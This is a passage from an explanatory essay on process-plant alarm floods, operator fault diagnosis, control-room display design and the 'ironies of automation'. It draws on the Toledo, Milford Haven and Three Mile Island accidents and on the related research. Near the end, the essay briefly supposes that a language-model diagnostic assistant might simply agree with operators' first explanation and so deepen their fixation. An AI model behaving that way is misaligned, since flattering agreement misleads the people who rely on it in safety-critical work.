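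The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 injured 26 people and had much in common with the Toledo accident. After an electrical storm disturbed the plant, liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, and that the refinery had prioritised its alarms poorly. The alarm rate, 250 per 10 minutes, was close to Toledo's peak 28 years later.

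### One alarm, step by step

Milford Haven helped to turn alarm management into a discipline with its own standards. EEMUA, the British engineering users' association, published a guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The current, fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued an American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. An international version, IEC 62682, followed in 2014, and ISA used it as the starting point for its 2016 revision of ISA-18.2.

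Alarm rationalisation is central to all this guidance. Engineers and operators review every alarm to decide whether the plant needs it, how urgent it is and what the operator should do. The drum from the earlier false-alarm example shows how this works. Its level averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the alarm sounds at 56%. Suppose that liquid enters a compressor and wrecks it if the level reaches 90%, that the fastest likely upset raises the level by 2 points a minute, and that an operator needs five minutes to find the problem and cut the feed.

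The review team first checks whether the alarm is justified. This one is, because the operator can act to prevent serious damage. If the operator's only task were to phone the maintenance department, the message should go straight to maintenance. An identical alarm from a backup sensor on the same drum would not be justified, because it calls for the same action, so the team could combine the two.

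The team can then reconsider the alarm limit. At 56% the operator has 17 minutes before liquid reaches the compressor, but sensor noise causes about two false alarms a day. At 70% the operator still has 10 minutes, twice the time needed, and false alarms from noise almost disappear. A plant can often relax a limit once someone has worked out how long the response takes.

An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequences would be and how soon they would occur. An alarm warning that a compressor will be wrecked within 10 minutes deserves high priority. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that EEMUA and ISA suggest making 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. If half of all alarms were high priority, the label would not help an operator decide which to handle first.

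Next, the team prevents the alarm from repeating by setting a deadband, a margin that the measurement must cross before the alarm resets. Without a deadband, if the level settled at exactly 70%, half the readings would be above the limit and half below. With one independent reading a minute, the alarm would sound about 15 times an hour. With a 6-point deadband, the alarm would stay on until a reading fell below 64%, which would happen by chance only about once in 12 hours.

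A delay has a similar effect. An on-delay holds the alarm back until the level has stayed above the limit for a set time, and an off-delay keeps it on until the level has stayed below the limit for a set time. The on-delay uses up some of the operator's response time. Losing one minute out of ten is acceptable here, but the level in the naphtha drum at Toledo rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes.

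Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm temporarily when it should be silent, for instance while a technician tests the drum's sensor. The system brings the alarm back after a set period. Because this alarm protects a compressor, the team might limit shelving to an hour or forbid it. Toledo's system allowed operators to shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours. At 6:06 p.m., three minutes before the tower overflowed, an operator shelved two tower alarms. Both were true, and shelving them removed a reminder that the tower was still filling.

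Suppression is broader than shelving, because software can do it automatically according to the state of the plant. For example, it can suppress the drum's high-level alarm while staff fill the drum with water to test it, or the expected low-flow alarms after a unit shuts down. The danger is that the software may be using the wrong plant state. Staff at Toledo regarded the gas plant as bypassed, so a rule suppressing level alarms in bypassed units would have hidden the tower's alarms just when they mattered. The software that enforced the refinery's alarm settings was mistakenly keeping the gas alarm disabled, so a review has to check silent alarms as well as noisy ones.

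Finally, the team records the alarm's cause, the correct response and the consequences of doing nothing. Operators train with this record, and the plant keeps monitoring how often the alarm sounds.

### How much rationalisation can achieve

At Toledo, the simpler measures would have reduced the alarm flood but not ended it. The console received 765 alarms between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., or 102 per 10 minutes, and the six most frequent alarms accounted for 47% of them. If deadbands and delays had limited each of those six to sounding once, the rate would have fallen to about 55 per 10 minutes. If each of the 203 measuring points that produced an alarm had produced only one, the rate would still have been 27. These figures support the CSB's conclusion that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable. The Board's further conclusion, that operators could then have stopped the naphtha,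 is less certain because the flood would have continued.

Andow estimated that a full redesign often removes as many as half of a plant's alarms and might make floods 60% smaller. A 60% cut over the whole 12 hours at Toledo would have left an average of about 21 alarms per 10 minutes. To reduce floods further, Andow recommended automatic measures during the upset, such as grouping similar alarms and suppressing low-priority ones while several high-priority ones are active. Andow worked for Honeywell, which sells alarm systems, and gave no data for the estimates.

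Newer reports claim larger reductions in alarms. *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026), for example, describes a project that used Emerson's software. However, the total number of alarms is a poor guide to floods, because a plant can reduce it greatly by repairing a few alarms that repeat all day, without changing what happens when a major unit fails.

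### Targets, and what a monthly average hides

EEMUA 191 sets a target of fewer than one alarm per 10 minutes in normal operation and no more than 10 in the 10 minutes after an upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes as "hard to cope with" and more than 100 as "definitely excessive" and likely to make the operator stop using the alarm system. Every 10-minute period on Toledo's night shift before the fire was in one of these two ranges. The ASM Consortium recommends that a plant investigate whenever the rate passes 50.

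ISA-18.2 relies on averages over at least 30 days. It treats about six alarms an hour per operator as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage, and it recommends that a console spend less than about 1% of the time in flood. But 1% of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, which can all fall on one shift. A console with 43 separate 10-minute floods, spread over a month and many operators, gets the same score as one where a single operator faces a flood for seven hours. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of a flood, since a period with 11 alarms counts the same as one with 281.

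The CSB published the Toledo console's figures for 2022. The hours in the last column follow from the percentages.

| Period | Alarms per hour | Time in flood | Hours in flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% | 1.3 |
| February | 5.65 | 0.30% | 2.0 |
| March | 8.13 | 1.32% | 9.8 |
| April (planned outage begins) | 7.20 | 1.10% | 7.9 |
| May (outage) | 2.72 | 0.60% | 4.5 |
| June (outage) | 2.44 | 0.53% | 3.8 |
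| July (start-up) | 31.17 | 13.13% | 98 |
| August (partial shutdown and restart) | 15.39 | 3.94% | 29 |
| 20 September | 254.50 | 68.75% | 16.5 |

The CSB counted most of these months as meeting ISA's targets, and argued that short-term targets might have led the refinery to deal with its floods before the fire. The CSB's count makes the refinery's record look better than it was, because the console was clearly under 1% with the plant running in only two months, January and February. March and April were slightly over 1%, and the plant was down in May and June.

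The monthly measure did show a serious problem in July, two months before the fire, although a bad month is easy to blame on a start-up. BP's own guidance also included a short-term measure, whose worst category was more than 50 alarms in any 10 minutes. A better target would have helped only if someone at the refinery had been responsible for acting on it.

The CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, covering their number, duration, alarm count and peak rate. ISA agreed and supplied a plan and timetable, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). In May 2025 the CSB classed the response as acceptable but left the recommendation open. ISA had not published a revised standard by mid-2026 and still listed the 2016 edition.

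The refinery's new owner acted faster. It adopted EEMUA's guidance for upsets, began measuring alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and set up a tracker for consoles that exceed a chosen number of alarms in 10 minutes. Control engineers review each entry and decide on a remedy. In its December 2024 *Recommendation Status Change Summary* for the refinery, the CSB accepted these changes and reported that rationalisation had significantly improved the crude unit's console, but it gave no figures.

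### Where "10 alarms in 10 minutes" comes from

The evidence for a human limit of about 10 alarms in 10 minutes is weaker than the ASM Consortium's guidelines imply. According to the guidelines, nobody can take in and respond to more than that. EEMUA published its alarm rate target first, and researchers tested it after users questioned it.

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) summarises the first test, by Reising, Downs and Bayn in 2004. They watched video recordings of operators handling upsets in realistic simulator training and coded what the operators did and how often. They then used two separate models based on human cognitive limits to estimate that 10 alarms in 10 minutes was a reasonable maximum. They did not test this limit by giving operators different numbers of alarms and measuring when their performance got worse. The study was also part of the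 ASM Consortium's own research, so it is not independent support for the consortium's guidelines.

The Center for Operator Performance, a group of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University that varied the alarm rate. In the first, more than 30 students trained on a pipeline simulator and then responded to alarms in 10-minute runs. The researchers measured how quickly and accurately the students acknowledged each alarm and began to correct the problem. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* reports almost identical performance at the four lowest rates, from 1 to 10 alarms per 10 minutes. At 20, alarms began to queue. The academic paper, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, therefore recommends no more than one alarm a minute, the familiar limit of 10 in 10 minutes.

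That recommendation is cautious, because the experiment tested nothing between 10 and 20. The trouble could have started anywhere in that range.

A second experiment tested professional refinery operators and pipeline controllers in hour-long runs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per 10 minutes. Performance slipped slightly as the rate rose, but alarms did not really start to queue until it reached 30, according to Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator*. These results seem to show that professionals can handle at least twice the accepted limit.

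However, the comparison with the students is not fair. Only 5% of the professionals' alarms were high priority, so at 30 alarms per 10 minutes they saw one or two high-priority alarms. *How many alarms can an operator handle?* notes that the professionals saw fewer of the most urgent alarms at that rate than the students had seen at a lower rate. An hour in a simulator is also much shorter than the 12-hour alarm flood at Toledo, where the operators were moving valves by hand and answering the radio too.

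These results make 10 alarms in 10 minutes a sensible figure for designing an alarm system, with some margin for hard cases, but they do not show that people fail as soon as the rate exceeds it. The dispute hardly matters for Toledo, where the rate after 5:41 p.m. never fell below 48 alarms per 10 minutes, well above any rate the Louisiana researchers tested.

Alarm counts also don't measure how much thought each alarm needs. An operator can deal with a simple alarm in seconds, while one that requires a diagnosis may take the full 10 minutes. How the screen arranges alarms also matters. At 20 alarms per 10 minutes, the students did significantly worse with a chronological list than with one grouped by category.

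## Diagnosing the fault, and displays that help

With fewer alarms, the operators at Toledo would still have had to work out where the liquid was coming from. Operators diagnose faults using memory, procedures and their understanding of the plant, and they depend on what the screens show.

### Three ways to find a cause

In the early 1980s the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels of human performance, skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based, which need progressively more conscious reasoning. Suppose the level in a drum keeps rising although its outlet valve is fully open. At the skill-based level, an operator who has often seen this valve stick may recognise the pattern and respond almost without thinking. At the rule-based level, the operator applies a rule from training or a procedure, such as "if the level is high and the outflow is low, suspect a blocked outlet".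 When no pattern or rule fits, the operator has to work at the knowledge-based level and reason from how the drum works, using the fact that liquid that enters must either leave or stay.

Diagnosing a fault by recognition or by rules is fast, and usually right for common faults. Andow recommends diagnostic training because it makes more faults familiar. Reasoning from the physics is slow and easy to get wrong under pressure, but it can work on a fault that nobody foresaw.

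It also needs the right measurements. Suppose that 100 barrels an hour normally flow through the drum, that the outlet valve can pass at most 150 an hour, and that every 5 extra barrels in the drum raise the level by one percentage point. The table uses invented numbers to show four faults.

| Fault | Outlet valve | Flow in | Flow out | Level change implied by the flows | Change on the level gauge |
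|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much liquid arrives | fully open | 200 | 150 | up 10 points an hour | up 10 |
| Outlet partly blocked | fully open | 100 | 50 | up 10 | up 10 |
| Level sensor reads too high | fully open | 100 | 150 | down 10 | up 10 |
| Drum leaks | half closed | 100 | 50 | up 10 | steady |

An operator who sees only the level and the valve cannot tell the excess feed, the blockage and the faulty sensor apart. Cutting the feed is the right response to excess feed, but it would empty the drum faster if the sensor is faulty. The leak would not show on the level gauge, because the controller is compensating for it. The operator can distinguish all four faults by comparing the flows with the level.

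### Diagnosing while the process keeps changing

David Woods, an American researcher who studied nuclear crews in simulated emergencies, pointed out that operators of a running process have to keep the plant safe while they look for a fault, unlike a technician who can leave a broken radio on the bench. Meanwhile the symptoms spread, and both the automatic controls and the operators' own actions change the evidence. When the Toledo crew relieved the naphtha drum, alarms followed in the gas plant, which made one problem look like two.

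Operators are often right to act before they finish the diagnosis, because the fault may get worse in the meantime. An action can also test a possible cause. If the operator cuts the feed and the level keeps rising at the same rate, excess feed was probably not the cause.

In a changing process, a diagnosis that was reasonable at the start can become wrong, so operators have to keep revising it. Véronique De Keyser and Woods called failure to do so a "fixation error". An operator may hold on to one explanation whatever the evidence, consider every explanation except the right one, or insist that nothing is seriously wrong. A wrong first guess is not a fixation error if the operator drops it when evidence contradicts it.

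Operators find it hard to notice their own fixation because they can usually explain away each new symptom. In a 1984 simulator study of experienced nuclear crews, Woods found that the crews caught about half of their slips in carrying out actions but none of their misdiagnoses, which someone outside the crew had to point out.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known case of a crew holding to a wrong diagnosis. The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser controlled the pressure. It normally held about 800 cubic feet of water, with 700 cubic feet of steam above it as a cushion.

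Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's own water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let out steam. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. All of this was normal. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost water through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

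The control panel's light for this valve showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical power that opened it. When that power went off, the crew assumed the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the plant had installed the light after the same kind of valve failure a year earlier. IChemE's *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" is not an adequate substitute. Fifteen years later, the control system at Milford Haven showed a shut valve as open.

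Emergency pumps had meanwhile started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The reactor was short of water, but the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. If water fills the pressuriser completely, the steam cushion disappears and a small change in temperature or flow can cause a damaging surge in pressure. The operators had been trained to prevent this. The reactor vessel had no level gauge, so they also used the pressuriser level to judge how much water the whole system held.

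That inference works as long as nothing boils outside the pressuriser. At first the level rose because the pumps were adding water faster than it escaped. Then the pressure fell so far that water began to boil elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser. The level therefore stayed high while the reactor was emptying. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity.

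In Rasmussen's terms, the crew applied a familiar rule outside the conditions in which it holds. Knowledge-based reasoning could have exposed the mistake. Water at 580°F is liquid at the reactor's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch, but boils if the pressure falls to about 1,300. The crew had temperature and pressure readings but had to combine and interpret them. The President's Commission found that the operators were broadly familiar with boiling in the core but had never been specifically trained on its dangers.

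Other evidence also had plausible explanations. The pipe leading away from the relief valve was hot, but the crew expected this because the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident. About eight minutes in, they discovered that closed valves were blocking the emergency supply to the steam generators, a real fault that seemed to explain part of the trouble. Some important gauges were on the back of the control panel, and the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind. The crew finally closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, which fits Woods's finding about outsiders.

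In September 1977, a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio misread the same combination of rising pressuriser level and falling pressure that later misled the crew at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open on their reactor, which came from the same manufacturer, and they too cut back the emergency cooling. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at only 9% power, so it came to no serious harm. Engineers at the manufacturer and at another utility, and an official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recognised the danger before the 1979 accident, but nobody told the crews at Three Mile Island. Critics have argued that falling pressure should have made a leak obvious, but the fact that two crews made the same error points to their training and instruments more than to the individuals.

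At Three Mile Island, about 90% of the fuel rods failed. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve open. Afterwards, the regulator required plants to display the actual position of such valves and how close the reactor's water was to boiling. The industry also developed procedures that let a crew respond to symptoms before it has identified the fault.

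### Overview, trends and colour

The control room at Three Mile Island had its instruments spread over large panels. Computer screens solved some of the problems with this older design and created others. Ogden-Swift (2010), in *Advances in Abnormal Situation Management*, describes what operators lost when plants replaced their pneumatic control boards. Operators used to hear a gauge move, read the recent past from a paper strip chart and see every alarm in its fixed place. They would pull a component partly out of the board to remind themselves that it was in manual mode. A modern control system can hold far more information, but most of it is on pages that nobody has open.

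The ASM Consortium's remedy is a hierarchy of displays that the operator can see at the same time. *Incident Avoidance through Proactive Monitoring* (Reising, 2004) describes four levels: an overview of the operator's whole area, a summary of each process unit, details of the equipment, and individual measurements. The displays are linked, so selecting a unit also brings up its equipment details. An operator can trace a problem to a single pump without losing sight of the rest of the plant.

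In the interviews behind *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* (2025), nuclear operators said they found it stressful to have important data buried deep in layers of screens and to switch between screens frequently. An overview screen does not always solve these problems. Ogden-Swift notes that it may contain the wrong information or present it badly, and that operators may be free to close it.

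Trends belong on these screens because people are poor at judging change from numbers they remember. A drum level of 62% may be harmless if it was 61% an hour ago but not if it was 50% ten minutes ago, and a graph shows the difference at once. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) gives this reason for always displaying trends of the critical measurements instead of making operators call them up.

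Colour works best when designers use it sparingly. If running pumps are bright green and water pipes bright blue, a red alarm stands out less. The consortium's designers therefore reserve strong colours for alarms and other things that need attention. They also leave out decorative three-dimensional drawings of the equipment.

Ogden-Swift reports a test of displays that replace numbers with simple shapes showing each measurement against its normal range and alarm limits. Participants worked on a matching task while watching an overview display, because operators usually have other work to do. They detected 16.9% more changes with the shapes than with a conventional numerical diagram, and answered questions about the state of the process 6.4% more accurately. The presentation does not give the number of participants, and the consortium designed the shapes itself.

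### The ethylene-plant experiment

The consortium's main evidence for its displays comes from a 2004 experiment at an ethylene plant of the Canadian company NOVA Chemicals. The site had two nearly identical units. One had run for about 15 years and had traditional displays, with one window per screen. The other had started up in 2000 with the consortium's design, including linked levels of detail and built-in trends.

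Twenty-one operators volunteered, 10 from the older unit and 11 from the newer one. Each worked on a realistic simulator of their own unit. The simulated plant ran normally until a training coordinator introduced a fault, and the researchers recorded when the operator noticed it and whether they solved it. The four faults were a loss of vacuum in a steam turbine, a drifting pressure sensor, a safety valve leaking gas to the flare, and a bypass valve drifting open. The researchers chose these faults from eight candidates because they developed similarly on both units.

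The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Scenario | Noticed before the first alarm, traditional | Noticed before the first alarm, new | Resolved, traditional | Resolved, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| 7 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| 8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
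| All | 10% | 48% | 70% | 96% |

Operators with the new displays also finished sooner, in 10.6 minutes on average against 18.1.

A later presentation by the ASM Consortium still states the 96% average, but its four rows average 93% because it gives the new group's success in scenario 8 as 81%. Reising's earlier table has 91%, which gives an average of 95.5%. The 81% is probably a misprint, since ten successes out of 11 is 91% and nine would be 82%, as the same presentation rounds it elsewhere. With either figure, the new group resolved far more of the faults.

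It is less certain that the displays were the reason. Each operator used the display of their home unit rather than one assigned at random. A preliminary test found the two groups similar in experience, and operators in the traditional group could run slightly more plant areas. But the newer unit had also adopted other practices that the consortium recommends, and its operators had trained extensively on simulators before start-up. Practising many faults on a simulator should improve an operator's results in a simulator test with any display.

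Detection before the alarm is also an awkward measure because it depends on when the alarm sounds. Reising mentions that in one scenario an alarm led the traditional group to the problem sooner. An early alarm leaves less time to notice the fault without it, so some of the gap between 10% and 48% may reflect the alarm settings. In scenario 8 the traditional group did better, and nobody in the new group noticed the fault before the alarm. Resolution is the more convincing result, since it doesn't depend on the alarm's timing and the new group did better in all four scenarios.

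The experiment may have made the new design look worse than it is, because the traditional displays were better than the industry norm and already followed many of the consortium's guidelines, and because the new unit's simulator matched its real console less closely. The consortium also estimated that better displays would save the older unit about $800,000 a year. That estimate combined the experimental results with six years of incident records and ranges that the site's experts had assumed, so any doubts about what caused the difference also apply to the estimate.

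### Showing the limits that physics sets

The consortium's displays make familiar measurements easier to find and compare, while ecological interface design, which Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente set out in 1992, changes what the display contains. Designers first analyse what the plant is for and which physical laws govern it, such as the conservation of mass and energy. They then draw those relationships on the screen so operators can see when one no longer holds. The word "ecological" comes from a school of psychology that studies how people perceive their surroundings directly, without step-by-step reasoning.

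For the drum in the earlier table, the screen could show a bar for the flow in above a bar for the flow out, with a line joining their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should be steady. When more liquid enters than leaves, the line slants and the level should rise. If the drum leaks, the line slants but the level doesn't move, so liquid must be going somewhere else. The operator can see this even though nobody programmed the display to detect leaks. A meter that shows a reactor's margin to boiling works on the same principle.

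A mass balance shows that liquid is missing but not where the leak is. It also needs flow meters that many plants have not installed, and if each meter can be wrong by 2%, a leak of one or two barrels an hour will be too small to distinguish from meter error. Aviation researchers have also found a risk in displaying limits, since pilots who can see exactly where a limit lies may fly closer to it.

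The best test in a realistic control room used a simulator of a boiling-water reactor at the Halden research centre in Norway. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) compared three sets of displays. The traditional set copied the plant's original wall panels. The advanced set added small trend graphs and some graphics to the same diagrams. The ecological set showed mass and energy balances for the turbine side of the plant.

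Six professional crews took part, all from a plant identical to the simulated one. Unlike the ethylene operators, every crew used every display. Each crew trained for about seven hours and then worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered only three of them. A process expert watched and awarded points for actions that specialists had defined in advance as good performance. The researchers scored the minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it.

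Before the first alarm, when no procedure covered the fault, turbine operators scored clearly higher with the ecological displays than with either of the other sets. In the other three conditions, the ecological displays made almost no difference. The theory had predicted that they would also help operators with unfamiliar faults after the alarm, but they did not. Lau and colleagues suggest that by then operators were mostly carrying out plans they had already made, using controls that were the same in all three sets.

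Each crew met each combination of display and scenario type only once, so the evidence for the benefit comes from just six runs per display. The result also comes from an analysis that adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators found the work. But the crews had years of practice with traditional displays and only hours with ecological ones, which should have favoured the traditional displays.

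The team also measured situation awareness, which is how well operators perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. One published analysis found that awareness was better with the ecological displays in scenarios that went beyond the plant's design and procedures, but not in scenarios where procedures were available. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, drew a more modest conclusion from the results, that awareness was about the same with the ecological displays as with traditional ones. Anokhin (2017) reports that ecological displays considerably reduced mental load, reaction time and errors in experiments at nuclear plants.

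The Halden and ethylene experiments both show that a better display can help operators notice an unfamiliar problem before an alarm sounds, but their results differ on whether it helps afterwards. Because the Halden crews served as their own comparison, their result is less open to the objection about training, and it is a reason for caution about the ethylene plant's 70% and 96%. A plant that buys new displays can reasonably hope for earlier detection, but it will still need training and procedures for what follows.

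### Software that diagnoses

Engineers have also tried to automate diagnosis. According to Andow, papers on computer-based diagnosis in chemical and nuclear plants go back to the mid-1960s. Developers tried logic rules, probability calculations, fault trees, expert systems and neural networks. Around 2000, Andow could still find no proven method, even though matching a pattern of symptoms to a fault is in principle simple for a computer.

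Andow blamed the underlying fault models, which were much harder to build, use and maintain than developers had expected. One reason is that faults can occur together, as two independent faults did at Three Mile Island, and a plant with 200 possible faults has 19,900 possible pairs. The symptoms of each fault also depend on what the plant is doing. A pump failure, for example, looks different during start-up.

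A fault model has to be updated when the plant changes. When Toledo replaced its water-level sensor, for example, someone would have had to remember to enter the new overflow reading in any fault model.

The consortium's ambitious AEGIS prototype had one part that estimated the state of the plant and others that chose the next goal, planned how to reach it, checked that the plan was carried out and kept everyone informed. Operators from a similar plant liked it, but Andow expected such systems to need substantial investment in fault modelling before plants could use them routinely.

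A more modest approach leaves the diagnosis to the operator and improves the clues. EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005), a specification from the US electricity industry's research institute, specifies software that links alarms to their likely causes and consequences. The software should also highlight alarms that are unusual for the event in progress and expected alarms that have not appeared. A missing alarm is a valuable clue that operators can easily overlook when dozens of others are sounding. But this software needs a model too, because someone has to define which alarms each event should produce.

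Language models could reduce the work of building and updating such models, because they can use the procedures, drawings and shift logs that engineers already write for people. False evidence would still be a problem. An assistant that treated the relief valve's command signal as the valve's actual position would have started with the same mistake as the crew at Three Mile Island. An assistant that agreed with the crew's first explanation could also make fixation worse. It would be more useful if it listed competing explanations and, for each one, a reading that would rule it out.

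A fair test of such an assistant would resemble the Halden experiment. The same operators would work with and without it, on faults its developers had not prepared for and with some sensors giving wrong readings. Researchers would also need to record what operators do when the assistant's diagnosis is wrong, because an average score could hide a few serious errors among many small improvements.

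## Does supervising reliable automation weaken the supervisor?

If a diagnostic assistant were right for years, operators might get so little practice at diagnosing faults that they could no longer tell when it was wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on chemical plants and aircraft to argue more generally that the better automation works, the less prepared its operator may be to take over.

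### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance, which are mostly routine, and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks". But designers have also automated the response to many of the most dangerous situations, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. The operator's tasks are therefore not always the hardest, and designers can choose which ones to leave. Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to any failure that causes harm within seconds, and argued that nobody should build the plant if no reliable response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

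Bainbridge's next premise is that skill fades without use. Experienced operators need only a few actions to bring the level in a drum to a new target, while beginners overcorrect and make the level swing around it. An operator who has watched a controller for years may handle the valve like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a swinging level comes from a fault or from clumsy corrections. Knowledge of the plant's behavior also fades, because people recall best what they use often. She feared that the first automated plants relied on staff who had learned by controlling the process manually, and that later generations would never acquire this knowledge. One answer is that some skills last much longer than others, and that a simulator can replace some of the lost practice.

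Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has to act on much less information. But an operator who no longer has to adjust valves may have more time to study the whole plant and so understand it better.

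The argument also depends on people being poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. But more happens in a control room than in those experiments. Even in a calm month, the Toledo console produced an alarm about every 12 minutes. Those alarms may keep an operator awake, but they do not draw attention to a controller that is failing without triggering one.

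Engineers install a computer because it controls the process better than a person, which also makes it difficult to supervise. If it weighs more factors and works faster, the operator can't check each decision in time. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She may have overstated the point, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. An operator who compares the flows into and out of a drum with its level can catch a faulty sensor, even if they couldn't adjust the flows as well as the controller does.

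Even if every premise is true, automation can still make a plant safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators without automation handle 100 disturbances a year and mishandle 1% of them, which causes one accident a year. Automation then deals correctly with 95 of the 100, and the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 10% of the other five. Accidents still fall to one every two years. They would increase only if the operators mishandled more than 20% of the cases left to them. Every remaining accident in this example happens after a person has to take over, so any further improvement has to come from those cases.

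### Three different losses

Writers on automation often treat lack of situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill as one problem. Suppose a controller is holding a drum's level steady, but its valve is almost fully open. An operator who does not know about the valve lacks situation awareness. An operator who has stopped checking the valve because the controller has always held the level may be complacent. An operator who knows exactly where the valve is but no longer knows what to do about it has lost skill.

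Supervisors can lose awareness of the situation within minutes and may regain it by looking at the right screen. Complacency grows as the automation keeps working well. Skill fades over months or years, and a better display will not restore it. Any of these three problems can make it hard to take over a system that one has been watching rather than controlling, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Even when none of them is present, startle or confusion about which mode the automation is in can delay a takeover.

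Complacency is the hardest effect on the supervisor to prove. If an automatic controller fails once in ten years, an operator who rarely checks it may be using their time sensibly but will still probably miss the failure. To call this complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than the risk justified.

### Awareness when the automation fails

*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on awareness. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The researchers varied how much control participants had, from deciding everything themselves to leaving the decisions to the program, and then made the program fail. Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. They still noticed the basic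 facts but understood them less well.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Following a decision does not build the same understanding as making one. The experiment was too short for long-term skill loss to explain the result. The task was much simpler than running a plant, and a link between low awareness and slow decisions does not prove that one caused the other.

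The effect of automation also depends on how people use the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that automation could improve drivers' awareness if they were motivated or told to look for objects around them, but that their awareness was worse than in manual driving when they turned to other tasks. Later research has not settled how often they do so. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road.

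Rebuilding awareness takes time. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites about 27 seconds for drivers to recover from another task before taking over. At 100 km/h, a car covers 750 metres in that time. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) reports that in crises in industries such as oil and gas, it can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. That is closer to the 15 minutes or more that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves before a shift.

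### Complacency

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh shows why researchers believe complacency exists. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation caught a constant share of faults for some participants, either 56% or 88%, and switched between the two rates every 10 minutes for others. Participants with the constant rate missed many more of the automation's failures. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, the problem largely disappeared, which suggests that participants with several tasks had shifted their attention to the ones that seemed to need it more.

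People do not necessarily watch more closely when they have less to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which pilots tracked a target course, monitored a display and attacked targets. They always did the tracking and monitoring manually. In one condition the computer found and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon, while in another the computer also released the weapon. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves, even though this gave them more work.

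In most of these studies, as in the student alarm experiment, failures are far more frequent than in a plant. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and do better with later ones, so laboratory averages probably understate how hard a rare failure is to notice.

### Skills that fade and skills that last

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded the pilots' flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

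The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

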